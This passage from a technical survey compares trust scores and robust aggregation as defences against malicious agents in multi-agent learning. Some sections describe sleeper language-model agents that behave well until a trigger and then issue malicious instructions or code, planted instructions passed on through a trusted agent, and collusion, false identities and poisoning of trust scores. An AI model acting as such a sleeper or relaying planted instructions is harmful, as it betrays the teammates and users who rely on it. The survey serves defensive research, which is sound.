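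The filter compares each message with about 60,000 examples from normal flights. Its features include how much a drone's report has changed since the previous step, how it differs from the other reports, and whether the reported movement fits the reported speed. The Local Outlier Factor method flags a message if it lies in a much emptier region than its 20 nearest neighbours among the examples. The threshold is set on the assumption that 5 per cent of the normal examples are unusual. The drone uses a trusted message unchanged and replaces a flagged one with an average of recent reports.

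The faults were frozen messages, constant errors and random noise, at rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. Detection was almost perfect, with an average F1 score of 0.999. F1 combines the share of bad messages found with the share of flagged messages that are bad, and its maximum is 1. The filter reduced the average error in the formation by only 6.8 per cent compared with the same drones without it. The reduction was 9.5 per cent for noise, 6.8 per cent for constant errors and 3.8 per cent for frozen messages.

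The gain may be modest partly because the drones hardly need the messages. Each already knows its own position and the direction of its assigned place in the formation. The replacement values are also crude, since if a drone moves 1 metre per step, the average of its last five reported positions lies 3 metres behind it. The near-perfect detection score is hard to reconcile with the suggestion by Rudzītis and Chiumento that frozen messages are difficult to detect. They did not test attackers who imitate normal messages.

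### Finding bad traffic lights

*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, June 2026) rates whole agents rather than single messages. Murimi applies the method to simulated road grids with 25 or 100 junctions, where each agent controls one set of traffic lights. The agents use BayesG, an existing method by which each learns which neighbours to listen to. The attacks start only after training. A bad agent keeps its lights in one phase, receives inverted queue data, receives noisy data, or coordinates with other bad agents on the same phase.

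One of the detector's two kinds of evidence is the agent's behaviour. The detector groups traffic situations into eight types and records how the agent moves from one combination of situation and action to the next. A traffic light stuck in one phase produces a much simpler pattern than a working one. The Isolation Forest algorithm then counts how many random splits of the data are needed to separate each agent from the rest, and rates agents that need fewer splits as more unusual.

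The other evidence is the agent's communication. BayesG assumes by default that an agent uses each link with probability 0.2, and the detector measures how far the actual probability q departs from this:

k = q · ln(q/0.2) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/0.8)

A link with q = 0.2 adds nothing, and one with q = 0.8 adds 0.83. The detector sums this over an agent's links and averages it over time. The first version of BARD-MARL then computes

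trust = 0.5 · (1 − k̃) + 0.5 · (1 − ũ)

where k̃ and ũ are the communication and behaviour measures, rescaled so that the lowest agent gets 0 and the highest gets 1. An agent with k̃ = 0.2 and ũ = 0.6 has a trust score of 0.6. This rescaling makes the score relative, so some agent will always look the most suspicious, even if all of them are honest. The second version drops the formula and runs a single Isolation Forest on all the evidence.

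Murimi measures detection mainly by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad agent looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The paper highlights four results between 0.843 and 0.982, all with 10 per cent bad agents:

| Agents | Attack | Detector | AUC-ROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Inverted data | First version | 0.843 | 0.50 |
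| 25 | Coordinated | Behaviour only | 0.917 | 0.48 |
| 100 | One fixed phase | Second version | 0.982 | 0.76 |
| 100 | Coordinated | Second version | 0.982 | 0.78 |

The tests gave the detector the true share of bad agents, and it flagged exactly that many, so F1 equals the share of flagged agents that are bad. With ten bad agents among 100, an F1 of 0.78 means that about two of the ten flagged agents are honest. On the 25-agent grid, about half of the flagged agents were honest even in these favourable cases. A city would not know the true share, and a detector set to flag 10 per cent of agents would flag ten honest agents in a grid of 100 with no attacker.

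The averages over 10, 20 and 30 per cent bad agents are much lower. Each cell below gives the AUC-ROC for 25 agents, then for 100. The last row is for a simple check that flags unusual observations.

| Detector | Inverted data | Noisy data | One fixed phase | Coordinated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.752 / 0.388 | 0.530 / 0.411 | 0.364 / 0.742 | 0.392 / 0.721 | 0.510 / 0.566 |
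| Second version | 0.636 / 0.571 | 0.488 / 0.541 | 0.592 / 0.905 | 0.607 / 0.889 | 0.581 / 0.727 |
| Behaviour only | 0.589 / 0.503 | 0.541 / 0.524 | 0.584 / 0.895 | 0.602 / 0.880 | 0.579 / 0.701 |
| Communication only | 0.719 / 0.331 | 0.538 / 0.348 | 0.289 / 0.340 | 0.324 / 0.341 | 0.467 / 0.340 |
| Unusual observations | 0.620 / 0.628 | 0.511 / 0.607 | 0.337 / 0.705 | 0.380 / 0.713 | 0.462 / 0.663 |

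Removing one kind of evidence at a time shows that behaviour contributes most to detection. On the large grid, behaviour alone is nearly as good as the second version, while communication alone is worse than guessing for every attack, even though it helped to detect inverted data on the small grid. This is a serious problem for a trust formula with fixed weights, because half of the first version's score comes from communication.

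Simpler methods were competitive with BARD-MARL. The check for unusual observations beat both versions on inverted and noisy data in the large grid. On the small grid, a test of message consistency averaged 0.632 over the three attacks with results, compared with 0.612 for the second version. Ranking agents by reward gave exactly 0.500 in every case. Congestion spreads between junctions, so low reward at one junction may be caused by problems at another. A performance score like the one Ma and colleagues use would therefore provide little useful information here.

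Murimi also tested whether cutting the flagged agents' communication links improved traffic, without retraining the policy. It helped in some conditions but did not meet the preset success criteria across all of them, and it did statistically significant harm in one condition with noisy data. When the detector flags an honest agent, cutting its links deprives its neighbours of useful information. A bad agent whose links are cut still controls its own lights, so the queues it causes still reach the next junction.

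## Attackers who earn trust, and honest agents who lose it

Agents can learn whom to trust only if, over time, honest agents produce better evidence on average than malicious ones. If both produce equally good evidence, further observation will not tell them apart. Checking whether records are accurate, for instance, cannot expose the saboteurs in the stag hunt.

### When honest agents look better on average

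The strongest theorems on learned trust concern resilient consensus, in which agents exchange values to agree on a number while some of them send false values. These attackers corrupt messages rather than training data. In *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions (Extended Version)*, an agent observes a noisy trust value between 0 and 1 for each transmission. Robots could derive this value from physical properties of the wireless signal, which do not depend on the message's content.

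Suppose an honest neighbour's trust values average 0.65. A malicious neighbour attacks in one round out of five, and its trust values average 0.25 in those rounds and 0.65 in the others. Its overall average is 0.57, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 on that average would never catch it.

But its running total falls behind an honest neighbour's by 0.08 per round, while chance differences between two honest neighbours grow only with the square root of the number of rounds, t. The agent therefore compares every neighbour's total with the highest and tolerates a gap that grows faster than √t but more slowly than t. The table uses the tolerance from the paper's simulations, 0.15 · t^0.7, and assumes individual trust values have a standard deviation of 0.2.

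| Rounds | Average gap for the attacker | Typical chance gap between honest neighbours | Tolerated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 8 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 8.9 | 18.9 |

The agent is mostly guessing after ten rounds but will hardly ever be wrong after a thousand. The paper proves that the probability of a mistake shrinks fast enough that the agent stops making mistakes altogether after some finite time, although nobody can know in advance when.

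*Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (Akgün, Aydın and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to attackers who coordinate and who decide when to attack based on their own past attacks. The result still holds if attacks become rarer slowly enough, for example if the probability of an attack in round t is 1/(t + 1)^c with c below 1/2. With c = 0.6, an attacker would attack about 630 times in the first million rounds. If each attack lowers its expected trust value by 0.4, its total falls about 250 behind an honest neighbour's, while chance alone typically puts the totals of two honest neighbours about 280 apart. Such an attacker might never stand out, though it would also attack less and less often.

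Evidence from outside the messages also lets a network survive more attackers. According to *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023), classical results usually require malicious agents to make up less than half of the network, but with trust observations the honest agents can agree no matter how many attackers there are. *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) proves that the attackers' influence on the outcome stays bounded even if they account for more than half of the network's connectivity. In the simulations of intermittent attackers, the 10 honest agents reached agreement in every trial despite 15 malicious ones.

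The honest agents can agree on a wrong value, because attackers have influence until the others identify them. The final value can even lie outside the range of the honest agents' starting values. In the simulations, agents therefore observed each other for 60 rounds before they started to average, and no neighbour could have a weight above one tenth. *The Role of Confidence for Trust-based Resilient Consensus (Extended Version)* (Ballotta and Yemini, 2024) replaces the waiting period with a parameter for how confident an agent is in its own judgement of the others.

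All these theorems assume that an honest agent's trust values have a constant average and are independent from one round to the next. Agents that are still learning would probably violate both assumptions, because their behaviour changes with the data they receive.

### Five attacks on a trust score

Padia and colleagues attacked a Beta score in a simulated network of 16 connected devices, about 30 per cent of them malicious. The devices validate transactions on a blockchain, so the defence protects a consensus network rather than training data. A reinforcement learner monitors the network and can adjust the share of nodes allowed to validate, up or down by about a tenth at a time. They compared tabular Q-learning, a deep Q-network and a multi-agent version with one learner per node. The table gives the F1 score for detecting malicious nodes.

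| Attack | What the malicious nodes do | Tabular | Deep | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Penalise honest nodes at random, without coordination | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Collusive | Raise each other's scores and lower those of trusted honest nodes | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Adaptive | Switch between five strategies, depending on what has worked | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Byzantine | Send conflicting messages and use several identities each | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
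| Sleeper | Behave perfectly for 25 episodes, then attack together | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

For the deep learner under collusion, the paper's introduction gives 0.62, but its results table and abstract give 0.68. With five malicious nodes, flagging all 16 nodes would give an F1 of 0.48. The tabular learner's 0.50 under collusion is only slightly better than that, and the results against sleepers are much worse.

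Padia and colleagues conclude that several learners together cope better with coordinated attackers. They may be right, but the setup lists only one random seed, and the same multi-agent version did worst against the naive attack. The learners also used information that a live system could not provide. Their reward depended on which nodes were actually malicious, and one of their inputs, a "collusion score", measured the gap between the average trust of honest and malicious nodes.

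The sleepers used their good standing to lower the scores of honest nodes. The honest nodes fell below the 0.45 threshold while the sleepers stayed above it, and detection had not recovered by episode 100. The result therefore mainly concerns systems in which trusted participants can lower others' trust scores. It is hard to explain why the paper reports F1 scores of 0.8 to 1.0 before the sleepers began attacking, when they were behaving perfectly and should have looked honest.

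### How much bad behaviour a good record buys

A sleeper can also exploit the trust it has already earned. Suppose it starts with α = 1 and β = 1 and performs 20 good acts, which gives it a score of 21/22, or about 0.95. If it then behaves badly every time, its score falls below 0.45 only at the 25th bad act, when it reaches 21/47. If the learner weights each contribution by the sender's score at the time, those 25 bad contributions count about as much as 16 fully trusted ones.

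If the system applies a forgetting factor of 0.95 to both α and β, 12 bad acts are enough. A harsher rule, which Padia and colleagues apply to confirmed malicious behaviour, also shrinks α. If each bad act halves α, the sleeper's score falls from 0.95 to 0.84, 0.64 and then 0.40, so three bad acts are enough. Together, those three acts count as much as 2.4 fully trusted contributions.

Honest agents with occasional faults pay for this. Take a node that makes one mistake in every 20 acts:

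| Rule | Bad acts until the sleeper is below 0.45 | Honest node with one fault in 20 acts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain counting | 25 | Settles at about 0.95 |
| Forgetting, with a factor of 0.95 | 12 | Moves between 0.92 and 0.97 |
| Halving α at each bad act | 3 | Falls below 0.45 at its 23rd fault |

Under the halving rule, every fault cuts α back, so α stops growing while β keeps rising. The system excludes the honest node after 460 acts, 437 of them good. The rule is safe only if the system can reliably distinguish malice from error, or if it also forgets old faults.

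Padia and colleagues attribute their result to trust systems that weight recent behaviour too heavily. But old good acts protect a sleeper that relies on its own record, so giving them less weight reduces that protection. However, forgetting old acts also lets an attacker rebuild its reputation sooner. After falling below the threshold, the sleeper needs 31 good acts to get back to 0.9 with forgetting and 213 without.

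An attacker also does not have to misbehave all the time. In the long run, a plain Beta score approaches the share of a node's acts that are good, so with a threshold of 0.45, a node could behave badly more than half of the time and stay above it. Comparing each node with the most trusted one, as in the consensus work, would expose such a node.

### Two tests with sleepers among language models

In *DynaTrust*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of harsh trust scoring in teams of language-model agents that write code together. Some of the agents behaved well until a trigger appeared, then sent the others malicious instructions or code. This attack targets behaviour after training. The defence checks each instruction, updates a Beta score in which bad acts count much more than good ones, and isolates an agent whose score drops below 0.3.

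| Defence | Attacks blocked | Benign tasks completed | Benign tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolation after a single failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

Zero tolerance blocked slightly more attacks but made the team fail more than a fifth of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Language models make occasional mistakes that look like misconduct, and a score with a memory can allow for them. When Li and colleagues removed the memory and kept everything else, the system blocked fewer attacks and raised more false alarms.

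Being slow to isolate agents also leaves attackers in the system longer. In a run of 100 turns that included 20 attacks, the sleeper's score first dropped visibly at turn 7, but DynaTrust did not isolate it until turn 69. This delay is tolerable because DynaTrust also checks individual instructions and can block a bad one from an agent it still trusts. A learner that relies only on the sender's score would not have this second check.

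In *SuperLocalMemory*, the shared memory for language-model agents, a sleeper agent performed 100 normal operations and then began to write false content. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, below the blocking threshold of 0.3. The experiment used a Beta score that starts at 0.67, not the update rule that starts at 1.0. If good and bad operations had counted equally, 100 of each would have left the score at about 0.50, so the bad ones must have counted for more.

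This sleeper lost trust because its misconduct was easy to see. Its false entries contradicted existing memory, and the system treats contradictions, flagged content and sudden bursts of writing as bad signs. A sleeper that wrote plausible falsehoods about new subjects at a normal pace would show none of these signs. Even the obvious sleeper ended only slightly below the threshold, so the system would probably have accepted most of its 100 false entries before blocking it. The simulation produced no false positives, but real agents also contradict the record when they correct an outdated fact.

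Whether a learner can remove the sleeper's earlier contributions depends on how it stores them. *SuperLocalMemory* records who created and changed each memory, so an operator can find everything a discredited agent wrote. If a pool of training records also tracked its sources, a learner could drop all of the discredited source's data and retrain. If the agents have already updated their policies and discarded the data, lowering the source's trust score only prevents further damage.

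### Accomplices and false identities

Scores that depend on ratings from other participants are open to collusion. Suppose 11 honest nodes and five attackers rate each other. The honest nodes rate everyone truthfully, while the attackers praise each other and condemn everyone else. After many rounds, the scores approach these values:

| | Attacker's score | Honest node's score |
|---|---|---|
| Each node rates every other once per round | 0.27 | 0.67 |
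| Attackers submit five ratings for every honest one | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| One rating each, but every attacker has four identities | 0.63 | 0.33 |

In the first case, an attacker gets four good ratings from its accomplices and 11 bad ones, so its score is 4/15. If the attackers can rate more often, the attackers' and honest nodes' scores swap, and a threshold of 0.45 would exclude every honest node and keep every attacker. Discounting ratings from nodes with poor reputations, as Jøsang and Ismail do, would then make matters worse, because the honest nodes now have the poor reputations.

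Counting only one rating per node per round fixes this, but it doesn't help against false identities. Five attackers with four identities each have 20 votes against the honest nodes' 11. A true majority of attackers has the same effect, and no way of counting votes can fix that, so the defence has to use other evidence.

There is some evidence that this works. In Padia and colleagues' Byzantine attack, every malicious node also had four identities, yet all three learners detected the attackers perfectly. Those attackers sent conflicting messages, which count against a node directly, and each identity had to earn its own trust. In the wireless networks of the consensus papers, defenders can sometimes tell from the signals that several supposed agents share one transmitter. Agents that exist only as software accounts leave no such physical trace, so defenders have to rely on measures such as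 waiting periods and low starting scores, which also hold back honest newcomers.

Agents can still use the opinions of others if they choose carefully whose to trust. In *Learning Trust Over Directed Graphs in Multiagent Systems* (Akgün, Gil and colleagues, 2022), an agent judges the neighbours it receives information from using only its own observations. It judges all other agents by averaging the opinions of the neighbours it already trusts. Accomplices therefore gain nothing by praising each other unless they also appear trustworthy to the agents that observe them directly. The paper proves that all honest agents eventually judge every agent correctly, provided that information can travel between any two honest agents through other honest agents and that at least one honest agent directly observes each malicious one.

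DynaTrust is more exposed. It refers doubtful instructions to a jury of agents with relevant expertise and weights each vote by the juror's trust score and self-reported confidence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who dominate one field of expertise could approve each other's instructions. Jurors can also give their own votes more weight by overstating their confidence.

Attackers don't need a good trust score if they can get their data to an agent that has one. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes an attacker who compromises a poorly rated agent and plants malicious instructions in the data it produces. A highly rated agent uses these data in its analysis and passes the result on to users who trust it. The highly rated agent is honest, so nothing in its past conduct would reveal the attack. In shared training, an honest agent that has learned from poisoned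 data could pass on the damage in the same way. A defence would have to track where data came from as well as which agent delivered them.

### Honest agents that look wrong

The consensus theorems also assume that all honest agents have the same average trust value. Suppose one honest robot works behind a metal wall that disturbs its signal, so its trust values average 0.60, while those of the other honest robots average 0.65. Its total falls behind theirs by an average of 0.05 per round. With the tolerance used in the simulations, the expected gap exceeds the limit after about 39 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the expected gap is 50 and the limit is 18.9. More evidence makes the false exclusion more certain, because the robot's average is in fact lower.

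A neighbour could instead tolerate a gap that grows by 0.06 every round. The robot behind the wall would then keep its place. But an attacker who loses 0.4 in expected trust with each attack could attack in up to 15 per cent of rounds for ever without exceeding the limit. Any allowance for unusual honest agents is also an allowance for attackers who stay within it. (Impossibility results for agents whose local rewards differ set limits on methods without trust scores too.)

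False exclusions happen even when all honest agents are alike. In the simulations of intermittent attackers, agents soon identified attackers that gave themselves away in 80 per cent of rounds, and most of the remaining error came from honest neighbours that the agents had wrongly excluded. After 60 rounds, the tolerance was only slightly larger than the typical chance gap between two honest agents. A wider tolerance would have kept more honest neighbours, but also kept the attackers for longer.

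The harm from wrongly excluding an agent depends on what it contributed. DynaTrust replaces an isolated agent with a fresh copy that has the same role but none of its memory, so the team loses little if the agent was honest. But when only one car is driving on ice, excluding it loses data that no other car can provide.

An independent test can distinguish unusual agents from malicious ones if it is run under the same conditions. For example, someone could check the car's reports by driving a trusted car on the same ice. Padia and colleagues propose monitoring each node for sudden changes in its own behaviour, which would avoid penalising an agent that has always been unusual. They note that this method could penalise honest nodes whose behaviour is irregular.

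*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) studies a game in which language-model agents pay to check their teammates and the team tries to save as many coins as it can. In every scenario with adversity, the type of agent that never came to trust anyone did worst, and the type that formed trust fastest and committed to its decisions did best. A penalty for indecision, rather than misplaced trust, caused 99 per cent of deaths among agents of the first type. The ranking of the types in between changed with the kind of adversity, so no single level of checking among them was best throughout. A game with a milder penalty for delay, or with more patient attackers, might well reverse the order of the best and worst types.

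## Robust estimation without trust scores

A learner can also limit the damage from bad data without judging who supplied it. Robust estimation, a branch of statistics, replaces the average with estimates that a minority of extreme values can barely affect. Robust aggregation applies these methods to the updates that agents send to a server or to each other. It usually keeps no record of agents' past conduct, so a sleeper attacker gains nothing by behaving well first.

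### Seven numbers, two of them false

Suppose seven agents each send a number. The five honest agents send 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, which average 10, and the two attackers can send anything. The receiver could use one of these instead of the mean:

- The median is the middle number in order of size.
- The trimmed mean is the average after removing the f largest and f smallest numbers, here with f = 2.
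- The medoid is the number in the set with the smallest total distance to all the others.

| | Honest agents only | Attackers both send 100 | Attackers both send 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 35.7 | 10.6 |
| Median | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Trimmed mean | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Medoid | 10 | 11 | 11 |

When the attackers send 100, the mean is off by almost 26 and the robust estimates by only 1. But the attackers shift the robust estimates just as far by sending 12, a number an honest agent also sent. Robust estimation therefore limits the attackers' influence to roughly the spread of the honest numbers but does not remove it. If the numbers are updates to a parameter, a shift of 1 per round could add up to 100 after 100 rounds, unless the honest updates pull the parameter back. Errors also add up across parameters, since a shift of 1 in each of 10,000 parameters moves the whole update by a distance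 of 100.

Trimming works only if f is large enough. If the receiver expected a single attacker and set f to 1, one of the 100s would remain and the trimmed mean would be 28.4.

The median and trimmed mean treat each entry in a list of numbers separately, so the result can be a list that nobody sent. For example, the median of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 0). The medoid is always one of the lists sent. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the lists, whether or not anyone sent it.

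### Trimming and medoids in multi-agent learning

*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) applied trimming to a network of agents that each have a policy and a critic. Each agent receives a private reward, but the honest agents are trained to maximise their average reward, so they share critic parameters with their neighbours. Earlier work had shown that a single selfish agent in such a network can lead all the others to maximise its reward instead.

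An earlier defence trims each parameter separately, dropping the H largest and H smallest values, where H is the largest number of attackers an agent may have among its neighbours. An attacker can still push chosen parameters to the edge of the remaining range, making the agents overrate some features of a state. Figura and colleagues instead have each agent convert a neighbour's parameters into a single number, an estimate of the neighbour's prediction error at the current step. The agent trims these numbers, averages those that remain and uses the result to update its own critic. An attacker can send any parameters, but they affect the update only through that one number.

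They prove that the honest agents' critics converge and that their policies end up near a local optimum, provided that the attackers' policies eventually stop changing. The network must also be connected well enough that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with 2H + 1 or more neighbours outside its group.

The optimum here is the best the honest agents can do while the attackers are present. In the stag hunt with three saboteurs, the optimum is to hunt hare. Trimming protects agents from false messages, but not from accurate experience of other agents' bad behaviour.

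*Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation* (Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that learn in separate copies of a task and share their parameters. Besides the medoid, it uses a soft-medoid, a weighted average in which each update's weight is proportional to exp(−D/T), where D is the update's total distance to the others. A lower T makes the weights more unequal. With T = 10, an attacker who sends 100 in the example above has practically no weight, but one who sends 12 has 90 per cent of the weight of the honest agent who sends 11. Bhowmick and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers keep their changes small, so the attackers' weights do not fall to zero.

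Both methods keep the result bounded as long as honest agents outnumber attackers in each neighbourhood, counting the agent itself. In the tests, four of the eight agents had only one neighbour, so this guarantee would not have held for any of those four whose neighbour was malicious.

In these tests, the attacker altered the parameters that one agent sent to a target agent with two neighbours. If the target averages the values, the attacker can choose the exact result. For example, if the other two values are 1 and 2 and the attacker wants an average of 5, it sends 12. If the target takes the median, the attacker can only move the result between the other two values. The soft-medoid gave the highest average reward when there was no attack. Averaging and the median each did poorly against the attack designed for it.

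### Separate groups that vote

*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* presents strong evidence against relying on robust aggregation alone. In its "Normalized attack", malicious agents send updates that turn the combined update as far as possible from the direction it would take if every agent were honest. The attacker has to know the server's aggregation rule, because it checks each candidate update against that rule as it searches first for the best direction and then for the best length.

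In the main tests, nine of 30 agents were malicious. When the server used the median, the attack reduced its score on Lunar Lander from 219.3 to −33.3. Another rule, FedPG-BR, which is specific to reinforcement learning, keeps only updates close to a median and combines them with an update from the server's own play. The attack reduced its score on CartPole from the maximum of 500 to 101.4. An attacker who could see only the malicious agents' updates still reduced it to 242.6.

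Even crude data poisoning can work. When the malicious agents acted at random during training, a server that used the trimmed mean scored 152.7 out of 1,000 on the Inverted Pendulum task. The robust rules were also vulnerable to attacks that began halfway through training.

The paper's own defence divides the agents into groups by identifier. Each group trains a separate policy with a robust aggregation rule, and the trained policies vote on every action. For continuous actions, such as forces, the system instead uses the geometric median of the groups' choices.

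The guarantee follows from counting votes. A malicious agent belongs to one group, so it can corrupt at most one vote, at worst moving it from the leading action to the runner-up. If five groups all agree, two malicious agents cannot change the action. A four-to-one vote is safe against only one malicious agent, and a three-to-two vote is not safe against any.

For continuous actions with K groups and n′ malicious agents, the attack can move the chosen action by at most

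2w(K − n′)/(K − 2n′)

where w is the largest distance between any group's choice and the combined choice before the attack. With five groups, the limit is about 2.7w for one malicious agent and 6w for two. The formula requires n′ to be less than half of K.

The defence performed much better in tests than the theorems guarantee. A formal guarantee against nine malicious agents would need at least 18 groups in full agreement, which would mean fewer than two agents per group. With five groups and nine malicious agents, FedPG-BR scored 500 on CartPole under the Normalized attack, and the trimmed mean scored 1,000 on Inverted Pendulum when the malicious agents acted at random. The defence also remained effective on CartPole when 40 per cent of the agents were malicious.

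Robust rules were needed inside the groups because groups that used a plain average remained vulnerable. It is less clear why rules that failed with 30 agents worked in groups of about six. One possible reason is that the attackers were unevenly spread. If the groups had 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1 malicious agents, for example, most groups would have a much smaller share of attackers than the whole system.

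Each agent trains in only one group, so its training takes no more computation than before. But each policy learns from only about a fifth of the agents, and whoever uses the system has to run five policies. False identities are also a problem, since an attacker who could create them might place one in each of three groups.

### Learning from corrupted preferences

Nika and colleagues provide the strongest guarantees for learning from stored data from games. Their learner uses preference records, and an attacker may have altered a fraction ε of them. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. The learner looks for a joint policy with a small Nash gap, which is the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating alone.

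In trimmed likelihood estimation, the learner first removes records with unusual features and makes an initial guess at the reward function. It then calculates how probable each label is under that guess, sets aside the fraction ε of records with the least probable labels, and fits the reward function again to the rest. It repeats this until the fit stops improving. If one trajectory is better than the other by 4 units of reward, a flipped label has a probability of 1.8 per cent, so the learner will probably drop it. If the difference is 0.2, the probability is 45 per cent and the flipped label will probably stay, but it also does less harm. The learner also drops some honest labels, because people sometimes prefer the worse trajectory.

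The learner works backward from the last step, estimating Q-values with robust regression, which tolerates a fraction ε of false records. For each agent, it calculates a cautious estimate of what the agent earns under a joint policy and an optimistic estimate of what the agent could earn with its best response.

**Gap minimisation.** For each agent, the learner subtracts the cautious estimate from the optimistic one. It then adds up the differences and chooses the policy with the smallest total. In chicken, if every estimate allows for an error of 0.2, the estimated gap is 2.8 for mutual swerving (true gap 2) and 0.8 for the equilibrium in which only one driver swerves (true gap 0). With high probability, the estimated gap is at least as large as the true one, so a small estimate is good evidence that the policy is close to an equilibrium.

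How much the corruption matters depends on the data's coverage:

| What the data cover | What the learner finds | Error due to corruption grows with | Computationally feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions in the feature space | Approximate Nash equilibrium | Almost ε | No |
| An equilibrium and single-agent deviations | Approximate Nash equilibrium | √ε | No |
| An equilibrium and single-agent deviations | Approximate coarse correlated equilibrium | √ε | Yes, for moderate problems |

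When the attacker's share of the records is ε = 0.01, the error is roughly 0.01 with full coverage and 0.1 with weaker coverage, ignoring constant factors. For the error to reach 0.01 with weaker coverage, the attacker's share would have to fall to one record in 10,000.

Coverage helps because it stops an attacker from concentrating its changes where honest data are scarce. Suppose an attacker can alter ten of 1,000 records of the game of chicken. If each of the four outcomes appears 250 times, the attacker can corrupt at most 4 per cent of the records of any outcome. If one outcome appears only 15 times, the attacker can corrupt two thirds of its records, which makes the majority for that outcome false. Full coverage made the false-equilibrium attack possible, but it helps the defender if the attacker can change only a small share of the records.

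With the weaker coverage, many reward functions fit the data about equally well. The learner therefore searches among them for one that makes the gap as large as possible, then chooses its policy for that case. Data covering only the equilibrium would give no guarantee, because the learner could not tell from it whether an agent could gain by deviating.

The bounds are better guides to how errors grow than to how large they are. The bound for full coverage includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps and is about 22,000 for ten steps. For two agents, ten steps and ten features, the main term of the √ε bound is about 356 at ε = 0.01. But rewards in this model are bounded, so the Nash gap in such a game cannot exceed about 126.

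The two methods for finding a Nash equilibrium are infeasible because they compare every possible joint policy. Finding a Nash equilibrium is also intractable in general games. The feasible method treats each step as a separate game. The agents repeatedly shift probability towards actions that would have done well, and their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Part of the running time grows like (nd)^log(1/ε), where n is the number of agents and d is the number of features. At ε = 0.01 with two agents, this term is about a million for ten features and about 40 billion for 100. Nika and colleagues have not yet tested any of the methods experimentally, and they leave open whether a better rate than √ε is possible with the weaker coverage.

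### An impossibility result for agents with different rewards

Robust aggregation works best when honest agents send similar values. In *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks*, Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on what any method can achieve when honest agents' rewards differ. In their setting, the agents have no central server, and each sees only its own reward. They try to estimate how much a fixed joint policy earns the honest agents on average, while up to f Byzantine agents may send false parameters. Murimi cites this result in the paper on BARD-MARL.

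Suppose four agents always receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one of them is Byzantine. The honest agents' average reward is 3 if agent 1 is Byzantine, but 2 if agent 4 is. If the Byzantine agent follows the algorithm, agents 2 and 3 receive the same messages in both cases, so they reach the same estimate, which must be wrong in at least one case. This holds however long they learn, and even if every agent can communicate with every other.

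A trust score based on conduct would not help, because the Byzantine agent does nothing suspicious. The only help the proof does not rule out is evidence from outside the algorithm that shows which agents are Byzantine.

The agents could settle for a weighted average of the honest rewards instead. Hairi and colleagues prove that they may then have to ignore f honest agents completely. Suppose the rewards of agents 1 to 4 are 1, 2, 2 and 4. A weighted average of the honest rewards must lie between 1 and 2 if agent 4 is Byzantine, and between 2 and 4 if agent 1 is. Agents 2 and 3 cannot tell which case they are in, so the only safe answer is 2. If agent 4 is the Byzantine one, this answer gives no weight to agent 1, an honest agent that might be the only car that drives on ice.

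The paper also proposes an algorithm in which each agent takes the trimmed mean of the parameters it receives and then learns from its own reward. Hairi and colleagues prove that, for models with a single parameter, the honest agents eventually agree if more than two thirds of all agents are honest. They do not prove that the agreed value is good, and it may never settle.

### Comparison with trust scores

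Robust estimation generally requires an honest majority, and trimming also requires a limit on the number of attackers. A trust score can work with a malicious majority if it uses outside evidence, such as a clean dataset or the physical properties of a signal. Without such evidence, it often needs similar assumptions. Murimi's detector, for example, received the true share of bad agents. It also has no formal guarantee.

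Honest agents' updates also need to be fairly similar, because their spread determines how far an attacker can shift the result. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing robust federated learning, therefore includes methods that reduce this spread before aggregation. One method, bucketing, has the server first average the updates in small groups. This narrows the spread of the honest updates, but each attacker then contaminates the average of its whole group.

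The main advantage of trust scores is that they use evidence from earlier rounds. Suppose the honest agents in the seven-number example swap numbers at random every round, while the attackers always send 12. After 100 rounds, each honest agent's average will typically be within about 0.14 of 10, so the attackers' averages of 12 will stand out. The median's error will be 1 in every round. But a trust score might also exclude an honest agent whose true value is always 12, while the median would count it like any other agent.

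Robust aggregation often requires less computation than trust scores. The credit score of Ma and colleagues requires test runs of every policy in every round, while a server can compute a median or trimmed mean by sorting the values of each parameter. Krum, a relative of the medoid, selects the update closest to a group of its neighbours. It needs the distance between every pair of updates, or 4,950 distances for 100 agents and almost 500,000 for 1,000. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a method that strongly limits the attackers' influence and whose running time grows almost in proportion to the amount of data. In the paper's experiments, the method neutralised many existing poisoning attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack.

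The error bounds for the median and trimmed mean hold in every round, including the first, but allow some error to persist indefinitely. The consensus theorems for trust scores guarantee only that agents will eventually stop misjudging which others are trustworthy.

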